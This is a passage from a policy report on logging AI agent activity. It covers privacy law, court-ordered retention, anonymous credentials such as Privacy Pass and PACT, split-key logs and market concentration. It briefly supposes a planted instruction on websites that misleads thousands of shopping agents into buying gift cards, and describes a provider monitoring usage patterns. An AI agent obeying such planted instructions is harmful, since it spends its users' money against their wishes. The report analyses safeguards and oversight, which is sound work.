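Advertising is an obvious second use for agent records. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that advertising systems may combine people's conversations with other signals to infer things they never disclosed and wouldn't expect the system to work out. Elena's lender, for example, might be able to pay to show advertisements to people who seemed likely to need money that week, without having to steal her log.

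### An order to keep deleted chats

Even a company that wants to delete its records may have to keep them. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they feared that users would delete chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own programs, including agents. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge left it in place in June.

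The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, when the two sides reached an agreement that the magistrate judge approved in October. OpenAI could then resume deleting chats within 30 days. However, the publishers could still request material OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI had to keep saving chats from some accounts the publishers had singled out.

In a separate dispute, the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing those details may not be enough to keep users anonymous. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users and replaced each name with a number. *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches.

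The 2025 order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep. A court can override a provider's promise to delete records after 30 days, but a provider that never stores them has much less to hand over. The people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had done nothing connected with it.

### Self-censorship

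People may change what they do just because they think someone is keeping a record. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about the scale of government surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, fell suddenly after the disclosures, by 20% to 30% depending on the comparison. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found a smaller fall, of a few per cent, for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

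The free-expression group PEN surveyed more than 520 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The writers chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overstates the effect. The Wikipedia and Google figures measure actual behaviour, but not each person's reason for staying away.

All three studies concern government surveillance after months of alarming news, and logs at a private company may worry people less. Many people already ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, even though providers commonly keep the chats for a time. The effect could grow if people learned that police regularly searched those logs. It would matter most to people like Elena, who might stop asking about depression or divorce when they most needed help.

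### Limits on keeping everyone's records in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly ruled on laws that make companies keep records about everyone in case investigators need them. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep metadata about all their customers for between six months and two years. The Court struck it down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, holding that it interfered with the privacy of practically the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime, and had too few safeguards.

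Several countries kept similar laws of their own. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that they could not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Governments protested that this would cripple investigations. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court kept the main rule but set out several exceptions, and it widened one of them in 2024.

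| What a country may require | Under what conditions | A possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable; for a limited time and subject to independent review | A temporary order to keep metadata about all agents during a wave of attacks |
| Keeping data about certain people or places | Serious crime, with objective reasons for the choice | Longer logs for accounts that have already caused trouble |
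| Keeping everyone's internet addresses | At first only serious crime; since 2024 crime in general, under strict conditions | A record of which account used which address |
| Keeping customers' identity details | Crime in general | The results of KYC checks |
| Freezing existing data quickly | Serious crime or a threat to national security | Preservation of the minutes around an incident |

The third column is an extrapolation, since the Court has not ruled on agents. Its decisions interpret a law on communications services, and it is unsettled whether that law covers model providers. But the Court also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy more broadly, so a law requiring every model provider to keep metadata about all agents would probably face the same challenge. The AI Act's logging duty is much narrower, because it covers only high-risk systems.

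The 2024 case concerned a French agency that identifies people who share pirated films and music. The Court allowed the agency to match internet addresses with names if companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can use them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. An agent identifier might satisfy this condition if it led only to a name, but it would not if it also led to a list of every website the agent had visited.

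### Carpenter and the American approach

US law has traditionally given people little constitutional protection for information they share with a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend the rule to a phone's location history. Investigators looking into a series of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of records about Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, or about 100 a day.

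By five votes to four, the Court held that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for such records. It gave weight to how much the records reveal, how far back they reach, and the fact that a phone produces them automatically whenever it is on. All three could apply to the metadata of an agent that runs all day. The 2026 geofence warrant decision went further and held that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search.

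*Carpenter* left the older rule for bank records in place, so Elena's prompts may have strong constitutional protection while her agent's payments have almost none. A 1978 statute does give her some rights when federal agencies ask a bank for her records. The distinction between prompts and payments is hard to defend, because four purchases were enough to single out most people in the card study.

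The decision also restricts only the government. It doesn't prevent a company from keeping, analysing or selling the records, and several US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

### What personal agents owe their users

European and British data protection law requires a provider to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary and protect it from theft. Data about health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects gets extra protection. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly. A log of visits to two depression clinics might therefore count as health data, even if it contains no medical information.

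These rules don't prohibit activity logs. Security can be a good reason to keep them, but the company has to justify how much it keeps and for how long. A possible future need would be a poor justification for storing everyone's prompts for years.

The ICO applied this law to agents in a January 2026 report. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* describes the report as early thinking, not formal guidance. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) lists data minimisation, transparency, security and the treatment of sensitive data among the duties the report covers. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers had changed their data practices by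 October after discussions with the regulator. Richard Nevinson of the ICO added that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Other regulators joined in as personal agents approached the British market. The ICO works with the competition, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explained how existing law applies to personal agents. In a letter to the Chancellor and other ministers on 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of companies that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026).

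KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), based on two published summaries of the letter, reports that companies must meet their legal obligations before launch and leave users in control. The letter lists fraud, misleading recommendations, and the sharing of personal data in ways users wouldn't expect as risks. It creates no new rules. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that engagement with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open". He also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services, where a mistake can lead to someone losing a benefit or a home.

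Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK about a week later. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the regulator had told Meta that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. Including the wider public is important because an agent reads messages from people who have no Meta account and have never seen Meta's privacy settings. Those people would probably have little control in practice.

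### The privacy of victims

Privacy can also be a reason to keep records. A harmful agent can steal medical files, impersonate someone or help a stalker find a former partner. Its victims have already lost privacy, and a log may be the only way to learn what the agent took and from whom. EU law requires companies to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, but that is difficult if nobody recorded which files the agent opened. If Elena's husband used an agent to track her, she would want the provider to have kept his prompts.

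Model providers already hold much of this material, so a rule that let investigators search 30 days of existing logs would add less risk than the logs' contents might suggest. The added risk comes from keeping records longer, letting more people read them and linking records that different companies now hold separately. An identifier that connected Elena's prompts, website visits and payments would harm her privacy more than another month of storage at any one of those companies.

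Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity, and think visibility into businesses' agents may matter more than visibility into personal ones. They point to US financial regulation, which requires identifying information only about traders above a certain size. A similar rule might require detailed logs from an agent that manages a hospital's computers and very little from one that helps Elena find a flat. It would miss some harmful personal agents, including the one that bought the gift cards.

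Keeping records longer involves the same trade-off. If a provider keeps prompts for 180 days instead of 30, a single theft can expose six times as many, and every customer bears that risk. The extra records help only when someone notices the harm after the first month, as may have happened with the Medicare breach.

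## Can records support a halt without exposing everyone?

A website can refuse an agent's next request without knowing whose agent it is, and a model provider can suspend an account without showing anyone else the prompts. Much of the exposure in Elena's case comes from working out afterwards who did what. Some designs try to separate that task from halting the agent.

### Signing a message without seeing it

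An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves a fact about its holder without showing who the holder is. For example, it could prove that the holder is a paying customer of Shopagent, the invented agent service, and hasn't used up this hour's allowance. The simplest kind relies on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. Chaum compared them to an envelope lined with carbon paper, where a signature on the outside passes through to a sheet the signer never sees.

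A toy version of the RSA signature system shows how this works with numbers. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, because the two operations undo each other.

1. The agent picks a random message, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It multiplies the message by the cube of the factor. 5 × 8 is 40, which leaves 7, and the agent sends 7 to the issuer.
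3. The issuer signs it. 7 to the 7th power is 823,543, which leaves 28.
4. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14, the issuer's signature on 5.
5. The agent shows a website the pair 5 and 14. The website cubes 14, gets 2,744, and finds that this leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The division in step 4 works because signing turned the cube of 2 back into 2. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. They can't link these pairs by comparing them, because a message of 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would also have reached the issuer as 7. Any other message the agent could have used has a factor that does the same. Real systems blind messages the same way, but with numbers about 617 digits long, so nobody can work out the secret key.

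### A limit on each agent, without a name

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, uses blind signatures to create tokens for websites. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how an AI platform could use these tokens for agents. Each customer logs in to the platform and may collect, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. A token is a random 32-byte string with a blind signature. The agent sends one token with each request, and the website accepts it if the signature is valid and the string hasn't been used before.

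This solves much of Bootshop's problem with the reseller who was buying up limited-edition boots. The reseller's agent can make no more than 100 requests an hour, the other 9,999 customers notice nothing, and Bootshop doesn't learn who any of them are. The technology already works at scale. *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans*, sysdesign-wiki's summary of an April 2026 Cloudflare post, reports that it uses billions of tokens a day, mainly in services that hide people's internet addresses.

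But if Bootshop later finds that one of those requests was fraudulent, it can't trace the token. If it gave the issuer the pair 5 and 14, the issuer couldn't tell which customer it had signed for, even with perfect records and a court order.

A website also can't cancel tokens that an agent already has. If Bootshop recognises an attack at the tenth request, it can refuse that request, but it can't tell the agent's other 90 tokens from anyone else's. The agent can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare strings and link the visits, so it has to collect more tokens.

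Limits of this kind work only against harm that takes many requests, such as spam, password guessing or copying a whole website. They could miss the agent that bought ten gift cards, which may have opened only twenty pages, or an agent that has found a security hole and might need only one request to exploit it.

### Credentials that a website can run down

Two newer designs at the IETF deal with some of these problems. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the agent contacts the issuer once and then derives up to a fixed number of tokens by itself. It can use the credential at several websites without letting them link the visits. The IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* lists ARC's cryptography among the working group's own documents as of March 2026. As with ordinary tokens, though, nobody can revoke an ARC credential once the agent has it.

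An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a balance that the website can change but can't see. Suppose an agent starts with 100 credits at Bootshop, which charges 1 credit for an ordinary page and 20 for a failed login. The agent could open 100 pages if it were shopping, but would get only five tries if it were guessing passwords. After each request, Bootshop returns a new credential with the reduced balance. If Bootshop is confident that the agent is attacking, it returns nothing, and the agent can't continue with that credential.

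The balance has to stay hidden because an unusual number would identify the agent. If Bootshop saw an agent leave with 73 credits and another arrive with 73, it could guess that they were the same agent. The agent therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a balance of 12 isn't negative, the agent writes 12 in binary as 1100 and hides the four digits. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden balance, which would be impossible if the balance were negative.

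Cloudflare measured what each design costs. The figures below are for 1,000 uses.

| | Blind RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 2.7 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Server time to check each use | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Data the agent sends per use | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
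| Website can cut off a holder early | No | No | Yes |

ACT takes the most computation to check, but the amount is modest. If a million agents each made 10,000 web requests a day, checking them would keep about 200 processor cores busy. The limit of one request at a time may matter more, because agents often open many pages at once.

Cloudflare suggests combining ARC and ACT. An agent would use ARC to introduce itself at each new website and receive an ACT credential there. The website could then judge the agent on its whole visit, which is safer than judging it on one request. But the design requires the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so only websites behind Cloudflare could accept a credential that Cloudflare issued.

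Google's Sam Schlesinger, who works on Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), told an IETF meeting in late 2025 that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT to limit AI agents. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, he lists the ability to revoke tokens as one of three reasons to prefer ACT. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), still a draft, specifies how issuers and websites would exchange the tokens.

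### PACT: borrowing trust from another website

A per-agent limit is useless if the operator can start again under a new identity, so the limit has to depend on something scarce. Apple's version of Privacy Pass depends on owning an Apple device. On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced an alternative, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

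The design would accept many kinds of scarcity, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing (Mozilla, 2026). Suppose Maria, who asked an agent to find a hotel, also pays for a VPN.

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor". It gives Maria's browser a small number of "Endorsements", which are blind tokens showing that she is a real customer.
2. Her agent visits a hotel's website, which relies on a "Moderator" to limit traffic. The Moderator can be the website itself or a service that many websites share, and it publishes a list of Anchors it trusts.
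3. The agent spends an Endorsement. It proves that one of the listed Anchors issued it, without showing which.
4. The Moderator gives the agent a "Credential" with a hidden balance, much like a credit token.
5. Whenever the agent uses the Credential, the Moderator can raise or lower the balance. To cut the agent off, it declines to return an updated Credential, and access through that Credential ends at every website the Moderator covers.

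The Anchor stays hidden because an Endorsement from a dating site or a clinic would reveal something about Maria to the hotel, and a list of all her Anchors might identify her as easily as four card purchases. Hiding it means the Moderator can't give a newcomer with a strong Endorsement more access than one with a weak Endorsement, so it has to set everyone's starting balance to suit the weakest Anchor on its list.

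An agent could carry its user's Credential, so that Maria loses access if her agent misbehaves. Or the company that runs the agent could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) point out in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* that in the first arrangement, the website can't tell from the Credential whether Maria or her agent is visiting. PACT would then hide what an agent identifier reveals, though the website could still control how much the visitor does.

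How well the control works depends on how many Endorsements one person can get. Schlesinger and colleagues multiply the number of requests an abuser can make before losing a Credential by the number of Endorsements they hold. If a Moderator needs 20 requests to recognise abuse, an operator with one Endorsement gets 20 abusive requests, and an operator with 500 gets 10,000. Some people would probably sell theirs. (Critics also fear that websites would end up trusting only a few large Anchors.)

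*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was still not in use on 31 July 2026. The technical work has moved into MoLE, the architecture that Schlesinger and colleagues describe, and a companion draft on its cryptography. Schlesinger reported that participants in a May 2026 workshop considered AI agents in the browser part of the same problem. Schlesinger planned to seek wider comment at an IETF meeting in Vienna. Mozilla acknowledges that many details are unsettled and that the system needs rigorous analysis.

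### What unlinkability gives up

Schlesinger and colleagues want the privacy to hold even if Anchors and Moderators conspire, and even if one of them later uses a quantum computer on traffic it recorded today. If they achieve this, nobody can subpoena a log that connects an Endorsement to its use, because no such log exists. A thief who stole an Anchor's secret key could produce unlimited Endorsements and defeat the rate limits of every Moderator that trusted that Anchor, but wouldn't learn where anyone had used their Endorsements.

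The protection covers only the credential. A website can still recognise visitors by their internet address, their browser's quirks or their timing. If an agent fetches a new Credential and uses it a second later, the Moderator can guess that the two events are linked. A dishonest Anchor could also sign each customer's Endorsements with a different key, so browsers need a way to check that everyone receives the same key. Maria must give the hotel her name when she books, so the credential mainly protects the browsing she does beforehand.

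Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same technique to bots. A website could still limit each bot's requests and admit only bots that a particular Anchor had vetted, but it could no longer keep a list of banned bots, audit what a bot had done or connect one visit with the next. They intend these limits to keep websites from telling bots apart and discriminating against particular ones. They add that some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords, would become harder to spot.

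In their version, a website may see which Anchor vetted the bot. If Shopagent were the Anchor, Bootshop would know that one of Shopagent's customers was visiting, as it would with Web Bot Auth, but it could also limit that customer separately. An agent could use one Endorsement at any number of websites. At each, it computes a code from the Endorsement, the website's domain and the current time period. If the agent asks the same website for a second Credential in that period, the code is the same, so the website can refuse. The code is different at every other website.

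The small hotel that received abusive refund demands through its chat window could use an anonymous credential to cut the agent off after a few messages, but not to identify the sender. The credential hides the agent from the websites it visits but doesn't change the model provider's records. To find the sender, the provider could still search those records for an invented case number that the hotel had planted in its reply. This wouldn't work if the agent ran on the sender's own computer, because no provider would have records to search.

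Some credentials are anonymous to websites but allow tracing later. In a group signature, a scheme that Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed in 1991, any member can sign for the group, and only a designated "opener" can find out which member signed. An agent's credential could similarly contain the customer's account number, encrypted for an opener, with a proof that the number is genuine. This would restore attribution, but a corrupt opener, or a thief who stole the opener's key, could expose every recorded visit. MoLE's privacy goals rule out such a design. A designer who wanted to use it would probably split the opener's key among several organisations, a method that can also restrict access to activity logs.

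### Logs that nobody can open alone

A model provider has to read a prompt to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep a readable copy. It could encrypt each entry as it writes the log and split the key among five custodians, such as a court, a data protection regulator, a university, a civil liberties group and the provider itself. Opening the log would take any three of them.

The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. If the key is 5, someone picks a random curve that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x + x², and gives each custodian one point on it.

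| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 8 | 13 | 20 | 29 | 40 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three custodians can reconstruct it and find its value at zero. With the first three shares, that value is 3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems use remainders, as in the signature example, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. They can also let each custodian do part of the decryption, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

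Splitting the key makes theft harder but access slower. If each of the five custodians had a 5% chance of losing its share to thieves in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of at least three shares being stolen that year would be about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. But the losses might not be independent, since five custodians running the same faulty software could all lose their shares on the same day. Access would depend on how quickly custodians respond. If each had an 80% chance of answering within an hour on a Sunday, at least three would be available 94% of the time. If that chance were 50%, at least three would be available only half the time.

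The delay need not prevent a halt, because the provider's monitoring software can check each prompt before it enters the locked log, and the provider can suspend the session at once. Only the later investigation has to wait for the custodians.

However, the provider could no longer search its own records freely. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past runs. If those logs had been locked, the custodians would have had to open all of them on a suspicion, or the breach might have gone undiscovered. Internal research agents have far less claim to privacy than Elena does, so a provider could reasonably lock customers' logs and leave its own agents' logs open.

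The provider could also limit what the custodians expose each time they unlock records by using a new key for each ten-minute window. If an incident happened at 12:04, they would open that window and leave the rest of the month locked. In the earlier example, that window still held 50,000 sessions. The search could run on the protected processors used for confidential computing, which would release the few matching sessions and keep the rest hidden, even from the provider's staff.

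None of this helps if the provider secretly keeps a second, readable copy. Encryption can't prove that no such copy exists, so customers would have to trust the provider or an auditor.

### Keeping less, and saving more after an alert

A simpler design is to delete most logs quickly and keep only those that trigger an alert. Suppose a provider kept everyone's prompts for three days, and kept the 1% of sessions that its monitoring flagged for 180 days. It would hold the equivalent of about 4.8 days of everyone's records, roughly a sixth of what it would hold if it kept everything for 30 days. A thief would get correspondingly less.

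The hotel would probably complain within three days, and an emergency request could then preserve the right session. The cardholder who noticed the gift cards after two weeks would be too late, unless the purchase had already set off an alert. Services Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, would also be too late.

Whether this works therefore depends on which sessions the software flags. It would miss some harmful agents and keep the records of many harmless people, such as security researchers and novelists writing about crime. The flagged 1% would also be more attractive to a thief than a random sample, since it would contain the conversations that looked most suspicious.

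### Keeping watch on the searchers

The custodians and the provider's staff could still misuse their access. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem with surveillance orders in US courts. Courts often keep these orders secret so that suspects don't learn of an investigation, but this also prevents the public from seeing how often judges approve them.

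In their system, a judge who signs an order posts a "commitment" to a public list. This is a short code computed from the order and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the order, but it won't match if the judge later swaps in a different one. Investigators and companies post their own commitments and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that what they did fits what the judge allowed. The courts' computers can also add up the number of orders without any judge disclosing their own count. Frankle and colleagues tested this and found it fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

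A model provider could post a similar entry for each search of its logs. Every entry would include a digest of the one before, so anyone with an old copy of the list would notice if the provider removed or altered an entry. The public part of each entry could give the length of the time window, the number of sessions searched and the number that an employee read. If those numbers rose as quickly as the number of geofence warrants did, people would see the increase within months.

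A public list can't reveal a search that nobody posted, so an employee who can already read the logs could search them and leave the entry out. Combining the list with split keys would help, because the custodians could refuse to decrypt any logs until they saw an entry for the search.

Later notice gives the people affected a chance to object. The US Wiretap Act generally requires a judge to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, though the judge can postpone this for good cause. A similar rule for log searches would inform customers whose sessions matched a canary by chance, who would otherwise never find out. A guilty operator would also be notified, but after three months this would seldom hinder the investigation.

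Neither measure stops an agent. They discourage unnecessary searches and cost little time, perhaps a few seconds to post an entry.

### Patterns without individuals

A provider can also publish or share only totals. Anthropic's system for this, called Clio, looks for patterns in how people use Claude. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, it works in four stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
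2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system drops clusters with too few users.
4. Another check removes descriptions that could still identify someone.

Without reading any chats, Anthropic's staff can then see, for example, that many people use Claude to build websites. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, the system reconstructed the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

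The minimum cluster size that protects Elena also hides a single harmful agent, so one purchase of ten gift cards would never appear. If the same planted instruction had misled 3,000 shopping agents, a cluster about gift cards might well appear, and Anthropic could train the model to ignore such instructions or warn the website that carried them. That would protect later shoppers, but the first 3,000 would already have lost their money.

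Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The company removed the accounts because their overall pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. This required tracing the pattern back to the accounts, so the anonymity depended on who inside Anthropic could see which data. A regulator that received only the finished clusters could not have identified the accounts.

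PACT needs totals of this kind too. A Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for an abusive visitor, so it can't easily tell which Anchors are careless. Mozilla proposes that browsers report the Anchor in pieces. To report the number 1, a browser could send 63 to one server and −62 to another. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from everyone, and only the two sums together give the total. If 400 of one Anchor's 1,000 users turned out to be abusive, the Moderator could drop that Anchor, but the 600 honest users would lose its support too. Schlesinger and colleagues haven't yet written this part of their draft.

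### Would access for investigators create new weaknesses?

In 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security experts published *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues) in reply to officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. The experts had three main objections to this "exceptional access". Secure systems delete keys immediately after use, but exceptional access would require someone to keep them. Any access mechanism makes a system more complicated, which leads to more security holes. Whoever held the keys would become an enormous target for attackers.

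Building wiretapping functions into phone networks has created security risks. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used those functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency tested phone switches with built-in wiretapping, it found security problems in every one. Salt Typhoon is a more recent example.

The argument was about data that companies had encrypted so that even they couldn't read it. Most model providers can read prompts, and many keep them for 30 days. Letting a court obtain one of those logs doesn't weaken any encryption, and a theft from the provider would expose the same 30 days of prompts whether or not courts had access. The first objection therefore hardly applies.

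The report's warning applies much more strongly if a law makes providers keep data they would otherwise delete. Customers with zero-retention contracts currently leave no prompts to steal, and a rule ending those contracts would create a new store of their secrets. The warning would apply in full to services that hide prompts from the company running them, because an access rule for such a service would be exactly what the report warned against. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, runs AI models on servers designed so that Apple can't read what people send.

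The second objection, about complexity, applies even to logs that a provider can read. A system that takes search requests from hundreds of police forces gives attackers a new way to reach customers' data. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who forged emergency requests from police. If requests could trigger automatic searches of prompts, a forger might get much more than an address. Providers can reduce this risk by checking each request with the agency and returning as little as possible, but both take time.

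The last objection is weaker against split-key logs for hosted agents, because the provider can stop a session without opening the stored log. The custodians can then take a day to consider a request to open it. Abelson and colleagues thought that investigators' demand for rapid access would make it impractical to store keys offline or divide them among several holders. They were probably right about police who need a suspect's messages within the hour. The same problem would arise for hosted agents if officials insisted on opening the logs as quickly as the provider can suspend an account.

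It is also unclear whose requests the custodians should accept. A provider with customers in 100 countries will receive demands from governments that treat criticism as a crime. Choosing custodians from several countries would make a bad request harder to approve, but it would also delay legitimate requests.

### Comparing the designs

Together, several of these designs could stop the harm to the hotel on the first day without anyone reading another customer's prompts. The hotel's Moderator cuts off the abusive agent's credential after a few messages. The model provider finds the planted case number in that day's logs and suspends the account within the hour. If the hotel then wants to sue, the custodians check that the request is on the public list and open one session the following week.

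The table treats each design separately and assumes that it works as intended.

| Design | Blocking | Attribution | Speed | Exposure if breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens and ARC | Limits each holder's requests, but can't cut one off early | None through the token | Immediate once the allowance runs out | No browsing history; a stolen issuing key allows unlimited tokens |
| Credit tokens and PACT | Limits each holder and can cut one off during a visit | None through the credential | By the next request | No browsing history; a stolen key defeats the limits |
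| Traceable credentials | Depends on the credential they are added to | Yes, if the opener agrees | Hours or days | Every recorded visit, if thieves get the opener's key |
| Split-key logs | None, but live monitoring can continue | Yes, if enough custodians agree | Hours or days | Unreadable logs, unless thieves also get three shares |
| Short retention with preservation on alert | None, but live monitoring can continue | Only if someone or something notices within days | Minutes, while the log exists | A few days of everyone's prompts, and months of flagged ones |
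| Searches inside the provider | The provider can suspend the matching account | Yes, with some false matches | Minutes or hours | Whatever logs the provider keeps, and the list of searches |
| Public access counts and later notice | None | None | A few seconds' delay to other measures | Very little beyond the published totals |
| Aggregate reports | None for a single agent | None from the report alone | Days or longer | Descriptions of groups; the underlying chats if the provider keeps them |

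## What follows when a few companies hold the records?

Split keys and anonymous credentials limit what a company can learn about Elena or Maria. But at each layer, a handful of companies still run most of the servers and largely decide which credentials count and whether to cut an agent off.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 26%, 19% and 16% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, both model providers, now sell in the same market, with shares of 2% and about 1%.

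Cloudflare is far ahead of other CDNs and similar services. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) reports that 23.9% of all websites use it, as do 83.9% of those where W3Techs can identify such a service. The closest rival, Amazon's CloudFront, had a 6.3% share in December 2025 (W3Techs, 2025). The survey gives every website equal weight, regardless of traffic. Cloudflare's 83.9% share falls to 60.5% among the thousand highest-ranked sites, and about seven in ten websites use none of the services W3Techs tracks.

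Six card networks carried 828 billion purchases worldwide in 2025, according to Nilson Report's *Global Network Card Results Worldwide* (2026). In the United States, cardholders spent $7.03 trillion with Visa cards and $2.96 trillion with Mastercard, so Visa had 70% of the two networks' combined total (Nilson Report, 2026).

The same three model companies appear in both a spending estimate and a customer survey, but in a different order. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on access to models for their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%.

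Some companies also hold several positions at once.

| Company | Machines | Models and agents | Web traffic | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Largest cloud provider | Sells models and hosts customers' agents | CloudFront | Runs a huge shop |
| Google | Third-largest cloud provider | Gemini | Chrome; helped to write Web Bot Auth | AP2 and Google Pay |
| Microsoft | Second-largest cloud provider | Copilot | Edge; a partner in PACT | Little |
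| Cloudflare | Runs customers' programs on its network | Hosts customers' agents | Largest CDN; keeps a list of signed agents | Backs x402 with Coinbase |

A company in this position may have to judge an agent that competes with its own. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent in its Comet browser that shopped on Amazon with customers' own logins. Amazon complained that the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome visitor. The complaint is fair, and signatures would address it. But Amazon had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from ads people see while browsing. If the agent had identified itself, Amazon could have refused it more easily.

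### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's list of signed agents raises the same worry about self-preference. When the list appeared in August 2025, positiveblue objected in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping* that developers must "Get on their list or get treated like a trespasser". Agent Community, more careful in its criticism, accepts that manual vetting and traffic minimums make the label trustworthy, but adds that this is why Cloudflare can sell it. The best experience is inside Cloudflare's network, where one company checks the signature, applies the policy and supplies the statistics.

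Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, had already made a similar argument about AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Cloudflare alone decides which crawlers go on its block list, and Hogg and Hwang ask whether a newcomer that competed with a Cloudflare partner might "conveniently end up on the block list". They give no example of this happening, and there doesn't seem to be a proven one.

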